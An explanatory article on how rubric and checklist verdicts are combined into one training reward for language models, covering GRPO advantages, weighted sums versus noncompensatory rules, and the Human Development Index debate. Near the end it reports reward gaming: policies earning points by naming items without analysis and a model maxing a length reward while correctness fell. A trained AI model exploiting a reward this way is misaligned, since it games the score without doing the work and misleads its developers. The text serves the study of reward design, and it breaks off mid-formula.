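# Combining rubric and checklist judgments into a single reward

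## What is a rubric reward, and where does aggregation come in?

A rubric reward is a number that a language model receives during training, based on how a second model marks its answer against a written list of criteria. Developers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, a program can rate an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against test cases. No program can check medical advice or an essay this way, but a developer can write down what a good answer contains and have a model mark answers against that list.

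A rubric is a written list of requirements for an answer, and each requirement is a criterion. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all answered yes or no. A model called the judge marks the answer, and its result on each criterion is a verdict. The training algorithm needs one number per answer, so an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into a single reward. This rule determines how much each criterion counts and which failures an answer can make up for by doing well on other criteria.

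Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-month-old has a fever and asks what to do. A short invented rubric for the answer could look like this.

| Criterion | The answer… | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| C | says to seek urgent care now | 5 |
| A | says how to take the temperature | 2 |
| B | warns against aspirin | 2 |
| D | mentions feeding and fluids | 1 |
| N | recommends a cold bath | −3 |

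N differs from the rest in that it describes a fault. It is a penalty criterion, and an answer that "meets" it loses points.

### From benchmarks to training rewards

Rubrics come from educational assessment, and language-model researchers first used them for evaluation. A prominent example is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. These figures appear in a survey by Han, Yan and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, which divides the history of rubrics into phases. According to the survey, rubrics were used mainly to assess model outputs up to 2023. In the phase it dates to 2025–2026, they became reward signals as developers began to train models for open-ended tasks with no explicit test of correctness.

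The phases overlap and the dates are the survey's own, but work from the time supports the general picture. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) still described prompt-specific rubrics as largely unexplored in on-policy training, which uses answers that the current model produces. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) point to a forerunner, the Rule Based Rewards of Mu and colleagues, which turned natural-language rules into rewards for safety training in 2024. They also note that the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest rubric-like criteria somewhere in the training or data pipeline, although the developers have only partly documented these practices.

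The aggregation formula matters more when a rubric score is used as a training reward than when it is used as a benchmark. In a benchmark, a crude formula at worst gives a finished model the wrong rank. In training, the algorithm changes the model in whatever direction raises the score.

### How verdicts become an update

The model being trained, called the policy, samples a group of answers to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. A judge that checks one criterion at a time therefore returns 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt. The aggregation rule reduces these to 16 rewards, one for each answer.

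Most of the work on rubric rewards then applies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares every answer with the others from the same prompt. If a group of $G$ answers has the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ receives the group-relative advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

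where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\text{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

An answer that beats the group average has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely; an answer below the average becomes less likely. In the notation of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the laboratory's reasoning model, each answer contributes the following term to the objective that training maximizes:

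$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the answer under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 based on one batch. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from a reference model. The rubric affects the update only through $A_i$.

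Adding a constant to all rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves every advantage unchanged. An aggregation rule therefore affects training through the order and relative spacing of the rewards it gives the answers to a prompt. If it gives them all the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the criteria from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how large the differences in reward were. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes a modification of GRPO, gives an example with two answers per group. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in the other, and GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages to both groups. Without the division, the advantages would be −0.5 and 0.5 in the first group and −1 and 1 in the second. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)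 describes the resulting bias, in which prompts whose answers hardly vary in correctness receive larger advantages. With a rubric, a difference on one minor criterion can produce a full-sized update if the answers score the same on all the others.

Finally, the basic version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. Even if the judge can identify which sentence lost points, the update does not use that information. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that requires a separate reward for each step of a solution.

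### Why the update needs a single number

Reinforcement learning of this kind maximizes an expected reward, but we cannot maximize a list of verdicts without first deciding which lists are better than others. This is easy for many pairs of answers, because one does at least as well as the other on every criterion. It is hard when each answer does better than the other on some criterion.

The training update also calls for a single reward per answer. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of several training methods, including GRPO, in the same form: for each token, the direction that would make the token more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient's sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Unless rewards attach to separate parts of the text, one answer cannot become more likely for its advice on urgent care and less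 likely for its advice on baths. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, lists a scalar reward for each output as an assumption of GRPO. The simplest way to use several reward components is therefore to add them up first.

*GDPO* keeps the component rewards separate for longer by computing a group-relative advantage for each one and then adding the advantages. This preserves some distinctions that are lost when the rewards are added first. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, includes a proof that aggregating before normalization maps many different combinations of component rewards to the same advantage, whereas normalizing each reward separately does not in general. *GDPO* still sums the separate advantages into one coefficient per answer. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, needs no numerical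 reward, but as Shan and Shao note, the aggregation function must then produce the preference. Both methods move aggregation to a different step, and someone still has to decide how the criteria trade off.

### The weighted sum and the alternatives

The most common aggregation rule is the weighted sum. Let $v_j(x,y)$ be the verdict on criterion $j$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that criterion. The reward is then

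$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, v_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

The numerator adds the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, including the negative weights of any faults. The denominator adds only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores exactly 1. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all weights, which is equivalent here because they phrase faults positively (e.g., "avoids misinformation") and have no negative weights. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria met.

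With negative weights, the score can drop below zero. An answer to the worried parent that only recommended a cold bath would receive −0.3. HealthBench, whose criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points, allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

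The denominator makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics, which is the reason Gunjal and colleagues give for it. It has less effect within GRPO, because all answers to a prompt share the same rubric and therefore the same denominator, which cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed contribution, whatever the other verdicts are. This is what permits compensation, the making up for a failure on one criterion with success on others. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not yet gone through peer review, sets such linear rules apart from those that encode relations between criteria and from those that leave the weighing to the judge. The main variants and alternatives are these:

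- Importance tiers are labels such as essential, important or optional, which the developer converts into weights.
- Penalty criteria, like N above, lower the reward when the judge finds a fault.
- A gate, or veto, cancels all or part of the reward if the answer fails a critical criterion.
- A pass-all rule pays only if the answer meets every criterion.
- A conjunctive group applies the all-or-nothing condition to a few criteria, which earn their weight together or not at all.
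- Holistic judgment dispenses with separate verdicts: the judge reads the whole rubric at once and returns one overall score.
- Probabilistic scores keep the judge's uncertainty, e.g., by entering a verdict as 0.6 where a yes-or-no rule would enter 1.

These rules can also be combined, as in a weighted sum that counts only if the answer passes a gate. Some proposals use none of these rules. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat the verdicts like a student's results on exam questions of unequal difficulty and use a statistical model to infer the answer's quality from the whole pattern.

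### Four answers to the fever question

In this example, the policy samples four answers to the parent's question. The positive weights in the rubric add up to 10. The four rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives the advantages in the last column.

| Answer | Verdicts of "yes" | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | A, B, D | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 0.5 | −1 |
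| 3 | C, A, B, D, N | 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 7 | 0.7 | +1 |
| 4 | C, A | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.7 | +1 |

Answers 1 and 2 both score 0.5. Answer 1 tells the parent to seek urgent care now and contains nothing else from the rubric. Answer 2 explains the thermometer, warns against aspirin and mentions fluids, but never tells the parent to seek urgent care. Answers 3 and 4 both score 0.7. Answer 3 covers all four desirable points but recommends a cold bath, while Answer 4 covers only urgent care and the thermometer and has no faults.

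Such ties do not depend on an unlucky choice of weights. Five yes-or-no verdicts can form 32 patterns, but this rubric has only 14 distinct scores, so some patterns must share a score. Yazdani and colleagues point out that under GRPO, different verdict patterns with equal totals receive the same reward, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. In this group, it discourages Answers 1 and 2 equally and reinforces Answers 3 and 4 equally. Every token shares its answer's advantage, so the recommendation of a cold bath in Answer 3 receives the same positive coefficient as the instruction to seek urgent care in Answer 4.

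## When may a strong score make up for a weak one?

In the fever example, Answers 1 and 2 tie because the weighted sum lets advice on thermometers, aspirin and fluids make up for omitting the instruction to seek urgent care. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research that studies choices between options scored on several criteria, have long asked when one achievement may make up for another. They treat this compensation as a claim about someone's preferences, which an analyst can check by asking about specific trade-offs. Several aggregation rules exist for cases where the claim is false.

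### Weights as exchange rates

One method uses no weights. *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2003) describes a consultant choosing between offices. One office is 20 minutes from his home, and 70% of his clients live near it. An analyst asks what increase in the share of nearby clients would make up for five extra minutes of travel, and the consultant answers 8 percentage points. The analyst can then replace this office with an imaginary one, 25 minutes away and with 78% of clients nearby, which the consultant likes exactly as much. The consultant would also pay $250 more a month to raise the office's services from the lowest of three levels to the middle one. By repeating such swaps, the analyst makes the offices equal on one criterion after another, until one office is better than the last remaining alternative on every criterion that still differs.

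The consultant states how much of one thing would make up for a loss in another, without saying how important travel time is overall. For a different office, a rent cut of $100 a month would make up for a drop in services from the top level to the middle. These trade-offs depend on where he starts. If 78% of his clients already lived near the first office, he would want another 10 percentage points in exchange for the same five minutes of travel.

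An additive value function puts such exchanges into a formula. If $x_j$ is the score of option $x$ on criterion $j$, its overall value is

$$V(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j(x_j)$$

and $x$ is at least as good as $y$ exactly when $V(x) \ge V(y)$. Each partial value function $v_j$ converts a raw score into value, and its curve can express the consultant's shifting rates. The weighted sum is the special case in which every $v_j$ is a straight line, $v_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$. One unit on criterion $i$ then always buys $w_i / w_j$ units on criterion $j$, however high or low the two scores are. In the fever rubric, one instruction to seek urgent care is worth two and a half warnings against aspirin.

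A weight therefore has no meaning apart from the units of its criterion. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluation and Decision Models* with a Belgian student who compared 14 used sports cars in 1993. If he measured acceleration in minutes instead of seconds, he would have to multiply its weight by 60 to keep the same preferences. Dividing every score by the highest one in the sample removes the units but can make the ranking depend on which cars are in the sample. With one set of weights, this method ranks a Nissan Sunny just ahead of a Peugeot 309 16V. When Bouyssou and colleagues drop ten cars that the student had already rejected and divide by the highest scores among the remaining four, the same weights put the Peugeot ahead.

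For this reason, Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a critical mistake to set weights by asking which criterion is more important. JRC's *Step 6*, a set of 2019 course slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on building statistical indices, gives the same warning and explains that in an average, a weight expresses how much an advantage on one indicator can offset a disadvantage on another. It is better to ask people to compare two improvements, each from the worst to the best level of its criterion, which analysts call swing weighting. The swing is easy to define for yes-or-no criteria, since it always runs from failing to passing. The weight of 5 in the fever rubric then means that leaving out urgent care is exactly as bad as leaving out the three other desirable points together, and someone who wrote "5" to mean "very important" may not agree.

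### When criteria can be scored separately

Even well-chosen exchange rates are not enough if the value of one criterion depends on the others. Suppose that two options share the same scores on some of the criteria. Under preferential independence, the shared scores have no bearing on which option is better, and replacing them with any other shared scores leaves the preference as it was. Formally, for every set $J$ of criteria, with $z$ standing for the scores on all the others,

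$$(x_J, z) \succsim (y_J, z) \text{ for some } z \;\Rightarrow\; (x_J, z) \succsim (y_J, z) \text{ for all } z$$

where $\succsim$ means "at least as good as". Every additive value function has this property, because equal terms cancel when we compare two sums.

The converse is harder to prove. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of it in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa built a practical method on such results in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Bouyssou and Pirlot present a version that assumes at least three criteria matter to the decision and scores vary finely enough for the analyst to find exact matches between options. Under these assumptions, a complete and transitive ranking has an additive value function if and only if it is independent and small gains, repeated often enough, can add up to any large one.

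Two criteria can be correlated and still be preferentially independent. Expensive cars tend to be comfortable, but a buyer can value comfort in the same way at every price. Preferential independence fails in the standard example of a meal described by its main course and its wine. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so the wine can't be scored correctly on its own. Rubrics have the same problem when the value of meeting one criterion depends on another. For example, if a rubric scores the number and the unit of a medicine's dose separately, a sum with equal weights would give half the points for "500" without a unit or "milligrams" without a number, though both answers are useless.

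Bouyssou and Pirlot report a common reply that such failures almost always come from a poor choice of criteria. One could add a criterion for how well the wine suits the food, or merge dose and unit into one requirement. This is sound advice for someone who knows which criteria interact, but it implies that adding the scores is valid only after somebody has found the interactions and written them into the list.

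With a limited number of grades, independence no longer guarantees that a sum will fit. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking for two criteria, one with the levels a, b and c and the other with the levels d, e and f. It satisfies independence and contains these preferences:

$$af \succ be \succ cd, \qquad ce \succ bf, \qquad bd \succ ae$$

If an additive function existed, the first chain would require $v_1(a) + v_2(f) > v_1(c) + v_2(d)$. Adding the inequalities for the other two preferences and cancelling the values of b and e gives the opposite inequality. Checklists also have finitely many levels, so a developer cannot be sure that some set of weights will reproduce the intended ranking, even after ruling out every case like the wine and the fish.

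### Rules that limit compensation

In *Noncompensatory Preferences*, Fishburn (1976) formally defined preferences that exclude trade-offs. Let $P(x,y)$ be the set of criteria on which $x$ is better than $y$, and $P(y,x)$ the set on which $y$ is better. Preferences are noncompensatory if these two sets alone determine the preference between $x$ and $y$. The size of a lead has no effect, so 0.9 against 0.3 counts the same as 0.9 against 0.89. Fishburn thought such preferences were probably much less common than compensatory ones.

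A weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts meets this definition, because a yes-or-no criterion allows only one size of lead, yet the sum lets several small successes make up for one serious failure. This is consistent with the definition because Fishburn allows two criteria together to outweigh a third, even if the third outweighs each of them alone. His definition excludes trade-offs between the sizes of leads, whereas the concern with rubrics is that success on some criteria cancels failure on another. Denis Bouyssou's *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (1986) gives four definitions of the concept, which differ in how they treat criteria on which the options tie. A reviewer described the paper's apparent goal as a scale for ordering aggregation procedures by how compensatory they are, and judged that goal far from attained.

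Without such a scale, an example can show how the rules differ. Option P scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three equally weighted criteria, and option Q scores 0.7 on all three. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.70, so a weighted sum gives them the same reward.

**The lexicographic rule** ranks the criteria and compares the options on the top one. It consults the next criterion only to break a tie:

$$x \succ y \iff x_k > y_k \text{ for the first } k \text{ with } x_k \neq y_k$$

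P wins if either of its strong criteria comes first, and Q wins if the third does. Fishburn proved that this lexicographic rule is the only noncompensatory one that gives a complete and consistent ranking when every criterion has at least three distinct levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explains that under this rule, no amount of a lower good can make up for a loss of the top one, and that Debreu showed no standard utility function represents these preferences. His result concerns goods that vary continuously, but with yes-or-no verdicts, a weighted sum can reproduce the rule if each weight exceeds the sum of all lower ones. Raising the weight of urgent care from 5 to 6 in the fever rubric would make it outweigh the other three desirable points combined, and Answer 1 would then beat Answer 2.

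**A conjunctive rule** sets a minimum level $t_j$ for each criterion and accepts an option only if $x_j \ge t_j$ for all $j$. The Belgian student began with such a rule, discarding six cars because of their brakes or road-holding. Bouyssou and colleagues reconstruct his minimum for both criteria as roughly 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. He had looked at the whole list before setting it, so it reflected what was available as well as what he wanted. A conjunctive rule only separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, so the student needed other reasoning to choose among the remaining cars. Gates in training rewards work the same way.

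**The minimum rule** gives each option its worst score, $\min_j x_j$. Q gets 0.7 and P gets 0.3, so Q wins, and raising P's first two scores cannot change that. The criteria must share a common scale because the rule treats 0.3 on one criterion as worse than 0.7 on another.

**The geometric mean** multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight, with weights that add up to 1:

$$G(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} x_j^{w_j}$$

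For P this gives $(0.9 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.3)^{1/3} \approx 0.62$, and for Q it gives 0.70. The geometric mean penalizes imbalance, but it is still a compensatory rule as long as no score is zero. Its logarithm is $\sum_j w_j \log x_j$, an additive value function with curved partial values, and Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that sums and products of this kind order the options identically. Unlike in a weighted average, the exchange rate between criteria depends on the scores. With equal weights, a small gain on P's third criterion offsets a loss three times as large on its first, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. Even raising P's two high scores to the maximum of 1 would leave it below Q, with a geometric mean of only 0.67. If any score is zero, the total is zero, so with yes-or-no verdicts the geometric mean becomes a pass-all rule.

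**The Choquet integral**, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, assigns weights to sets of criteria as well as to single ones. A function $\mu$ gives every set a value between 0 and 1, with 0 for the empty set, 1 for the full set and never less for a larger set than for one it contains. With the scores in ascending order, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and $x_{(0)} = 0$, the overall score is

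$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(x_{(i)} - x_{(i-1)}\right) \mu(A_{(i)})$$

where $A_{(i)}$ contains the criteria from the $i$-th lowest score upwards. In option P, all three criteria reach 0.3, and only the first two go on to 0.9, so its score is $0.3 + 0.6\,\mu(\{1,2\})$. If $\mu(\{1,2\})$ is 2/3, the result equals the arithmetic mean. A developer who thinks that the first two criteria are worth little without the third might set it to 0.4, which gives 0.54. Q scores 0.70 in both cases.

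This rule can handle the dose and its unit because it can assign 0 to either one alone and a positive value to both together. But with ten criteria, the developer must judge the value of each of the 1,022 subsets other than the empty and full sets, unless they assume that most criteria do not interact.

**Outranking methods** compare options in pairs, as in a vote. According to Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, they arose in France in the late 1960s after analysts had run into practical difficulties with value functions. Bernard Roy's ELECTRE I is the oldest and simplest of them. Option $x$ outranks option $y$ if it passes two tests:

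$$\frac{\sum_{j:\, x_j \ge y_j} k_j}{\sum_j k_j} \ge s \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_j - x_j \le v_j \text{ for every } j$$

The first test requires a large enough majority of the criteria to support $x$, where criterion $j$ has $k_j$ votes and $s$ is the required share. The second blocks $x$ if it trails $y$ by more than the veto threshold $v_j$ on any criterion $j$. With equal votes, a required share of 0.6 and a veto threshold of 0.3, P has two thirds of the votes against Q but trails by 0.4 on the third criterion, so the veto blocks it. Q has only one third of the votes, so neither option outranks the other and the method leaves them incomparable. With a veto threshold of 0.5, P would outrank Q.

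Bouyssou stresses that the votes, unlike the weights in a sum, are not substitution rates and do not depend on the units of the scores. To find a veto threshold, the analyst imagines an option that is better than its rival on every criterion but one, where it has one of the worst scores and the rival has one of the best. If the decision-maker still finds the option at least as good as its rival, this criterion needs no veto. Otherwise, the analyst narrows the gap until the decision-maker no longer objects. Because the threshold limits the gap between the two scores, the same low score may trigger a veto against a strong rival but not against a weak one.

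| Rule | P (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | Q (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | tie |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.70 | Q |
| Choquet integral, first two criteria worth 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.70 | Q |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | Q |
| Conjunctive, at least 0.5 on each | rejected | accepted | Q |
| Lexicographic, first criterion on top | 0.9 on top criterion | 0.7 on top criterion | P |
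| ELECTRE I, share 0.6, veto 0.3 | does not outrank Q | does not outrank P | neither |

### The Human Development Index

Statisticians face the same choice when they build composite indicators, which combine several national statistics into one index. In a sustainability index with a linear formula, enough economic growth can offset environmental destruction. In *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*, Munda and Nardo (2009) examine the axioms behind the usual formulas and develop noncompensatory, nonlinear alternatives with explicit assumptions. Most people who assign weights to indicators want them to express importance, but in a linear index the weights determine how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another. A voting rule like Roy's comes closer to treating weights as measures of importance.

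The best-known dispute on the subject concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), with which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2009 the index was an arithmetic mean of three component indices, so a country could make up for any loss of life expectancy with an equal gain on the income index, however short its people's lives already were. The 2010 edition replaced this with a geometric mean:

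$$\text{HDI} = \left(I_{\text{life}} \cdot I_{\text{education}} \cdot I_{\text{income}}\right)^{1/3}$$

The aim was to end this perfect substitutability and make poor performance in any one dimension show in the total.

Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, objected to how the new formula traded off the index's components. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he finds that the formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that it valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. He adds that most users of the index will not realize that the weight on longevity changed in this way.

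The first of these effects follows from the formula. A geometric mean with equal weights gives the most value to a one-point gain in the weakest dimension. One point on the life index is worth $I_{\text{income}} / I_{\text{life}}$ points on the income index, so the value placed on longevity falls as income falls. An invented country might have index values of 0.45 for life expectancy, 0.50 for education and 0.02 for income. If its income index rose to 0.04, the product of the three would double, so the life index could fall by half, to 0.225, without lowering the HDI. Under the arithmetic mean, the same rise in income would make up for a drop of only 0.02 in the life index.

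Francisco Rodriguez, a member of the team that produced the 2010 report, defended the new index. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodriguez considered the implied trade-offs irrelevant to the HDI and thought it "incorrect" to calculate them, but agreed that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion found this combination puzzling. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, another contribution to the debate, made a different argument, concluding that its results were odd for an index that critics claimed was biased against Africa.

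Ravallion has the better argument on the first point. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) argues that anyone who wants to assess or use a composite index must know the trade-offs built into it. Objecting to perfect substitutability is itself a claim about trade-offs, so a defender of the change cannot also dismiss questions about the trade-offs the change introduced.

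His own remedy, an index from a family developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, also has a weakness. It still sums the components, but applies a concave function to each one first. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) agrees that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Zambrano traces both problems to particular axioms and shows how to construct an index without them. An aggregation rule can therefore have sensible trade-offs and still rank whole cases badly, so a developer has reason to check both.

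### The case for adding up

The HDI dispute also illustrates an advantage of the weighted sum: its trade-offs are easy to see. Dividing one weight by another gives the rate at which one criterion makes up for another, and that rate is the same for every option. With the geometric mean, the rate changes from case to case, and it took an economist's paper to draw attention to the resulting trade-offs in the HDI. A sum also breaks down into one contribution per criterion, so a reader can see where an option gained or lost.

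Unlike a value function, outranking does not guarantee a consistent ranking of all options, and Bouyssou notes that extracting a recommendation from its results requires special techniques. Suppose three options have the scores (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). With equal votes, a required share of 0.6 and no vetoes, the first outranks the second, the second outranks the third, and the third outranks the first. Such a cycle would be a serious obstacle to using the method for rewards, which have to place all answers to a prompt on a single scale.

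Sums also limit the effect of errors in the scores. In an arithmetic mean of $n$ scores, an error of size $e$ in one of them moves the total by $e/n$, and independent errors partly cancel out. Under the minimum rule, an error in the lowest score passes through in full. The geometric mean is most sensitive near zero. If the true scores are (0.9, 0.9, 0.05) and someone records the last one as 0.01, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.62 to 0.60, but the geometric mean falls from 0.34 to 0.20. However, JRC warns that outliers strongly influence averages, though this is a greater danger for raw statistics than for scores between 0 and 1. Errors in the weights may also matter less than expected, because equal weights often rank options about as well as carefully chosen ones.

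Finally, a strict threshold can discard a good option over a trivial shortfall. After removing the cars with poor brakes or road-holding, the Belgian student made a second cut, which Bouyssou and colleagues restate as covering one kilometre from a standing start in less than 30 seconds. The Renault 19 took exactly 30.0 seconds and dropped out, although it had the best road-holding of all 14 cars. A Peugeot 309 stayed in at 29.6 seconds. In their weighted sum for the full list, the Renault comes fourth, directly behind that Peugeot, because the sum deducts points only in proportion to the 0.4-second difference and adds points for the Renault's road-holding.

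This defence does not apply to the student's first cut. He wanted to race, and he saw no use for a powerful engine in a car whose chassis could not hold the road. A weighted sum would still have let enough acceleration make up for poor road-holding.

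## How does the choice of formula change what the model is pushed to learn?

Training changes the model in response to the score, so the trade-offs in the formula affect which improvements the model makes. We can work out the pressure to meet a criterion by calculating how much the expected reward rises when the policy becomes slightly more likely to meet it.

### What one more success is worth

Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer from the policy meets criterion $i$, and let $W$ be the total positive weight. Under a weighted sum,

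$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\, p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}$$

The rate is constant, regardless of how likely the other criteria are to be met or whether they tend to be met together, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. In the fever rubric, making a mention of fluids 10 percentage points more likely adds 0.01 to the expected reward, however good or bad the rest of the answer is.

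The rate also ignores difficulty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards that concentrates on medicine, compares a correct decision about urgency with a reminder to stay hydrated. If both have the same weight, both earn the same. But the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy does not reliably have, and the reminder comes almost free from pre-training. An update changes the model's parameters $\theta$, and these move some probabilities much faster than others:

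$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\, \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The developer sets each criterion's weight in the rubric, but how fast the probability of meeting that criterion responds to training depends on what the model can already do. A criterion of weight 1 influences training more than one of weight 5 if its probability responds six times as fast. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective and does not claim to prove where training ends up.

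Now put several criteria into an all-or-nothing conjunctive group $I$ with weight $w_I$. If the criteria are independent, the group's expected contribution is $w_I/W$ times the product of their probabilities, and

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_I}{W} \prod_{j \in I,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

With a product, raising the probability of meeting one criterion increases the expected reward in proportion to the probability that all the others are met. Suppose the policy meets three criteria with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The rate of increase is 0.81 of the group's weight for the third criterion and 0.18 for each of the first two, whereas a sum with equal weights would give each a third. The product therefore gives the strongest incentive to meet the one missing criterion in a nearly complete set. If all three probabilities were 0.2, every rate would be 0.04, which is the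 sparse-reward problem of pass-all rules.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests these incentives before any training. It edits an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and records the average change in reward, in points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in conjunctive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
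| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 |

A paraphrase changed the rewards by about one point, so the only large effect is the 7.3-point gain from naming an item. Grouping the criteria removes that effect but does not heavily penalize deleting the key recommendation. The derivative suggests this is because an answer that would fail the group anyway gets the same reward whether it meets or fails one more of the group's criteria.

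Models can also favor easy rewards during training. In one experiment in *GDPO*, models received one reward for correctly answering a mathematics problem and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the maximum score for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the limit's effect.

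### A criterion counts only where answers differ

The derivatives describe the expected reward, but GRPO compares answers within a group. Because a common factor cancels there, only the ratios between the weights matter. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, split the remaining signal into one term per criterion. If $v_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ for answer $i$ and $\bar v_j$ is the group's average verdict,

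$$R_i - \bar R = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{W}\left(v_{ij} - \bar v_j\right)$$

Zhu and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation. Doing so would rescale every term in the group by the same factor. The terms for the four answers to the fever question are as follows.

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (urgent care) | +0.125 | −0.375 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
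| A (thermometer) | −0.150 | +0.050 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| B (aspirin) | −0.100 | +0.100 | +0.100 | −0.100 |
| D (fluids) | −0.050 | +0.050 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| N (cold bath) | +0.075 | +0.075 | −0.225 | +0.075 |
| Total | −0.100 | −0.100 | +0.100 | +0.100 |

The cold bath costs Answer 3 more than any single success earns it, but its four successes together outweigh the loss.

If Answer 2 had also told the parent to seek urgent care, the whole first row would be zero, and the weight of 5 would have no effect on this group of answers. The row would also be zero if all four answers had left the instruction out. A weighted sum therefore gives a policy that never mentions urgent care no push to start, however large the weight. With a product, if every answer fails one criterion in a conjunctive group of criteria, they all score zero for that group, so any differences on its other criteria are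 lost too.

Between these extremes, the effective weight of a criterion, meaning its actual influence on the ranking of answers, depends on its written weight and on how much its verdicts vary. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one reward component and the advantage for large groups. If $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation and $\sigma$ that of the total reward,

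$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\, \sigma_i}$$

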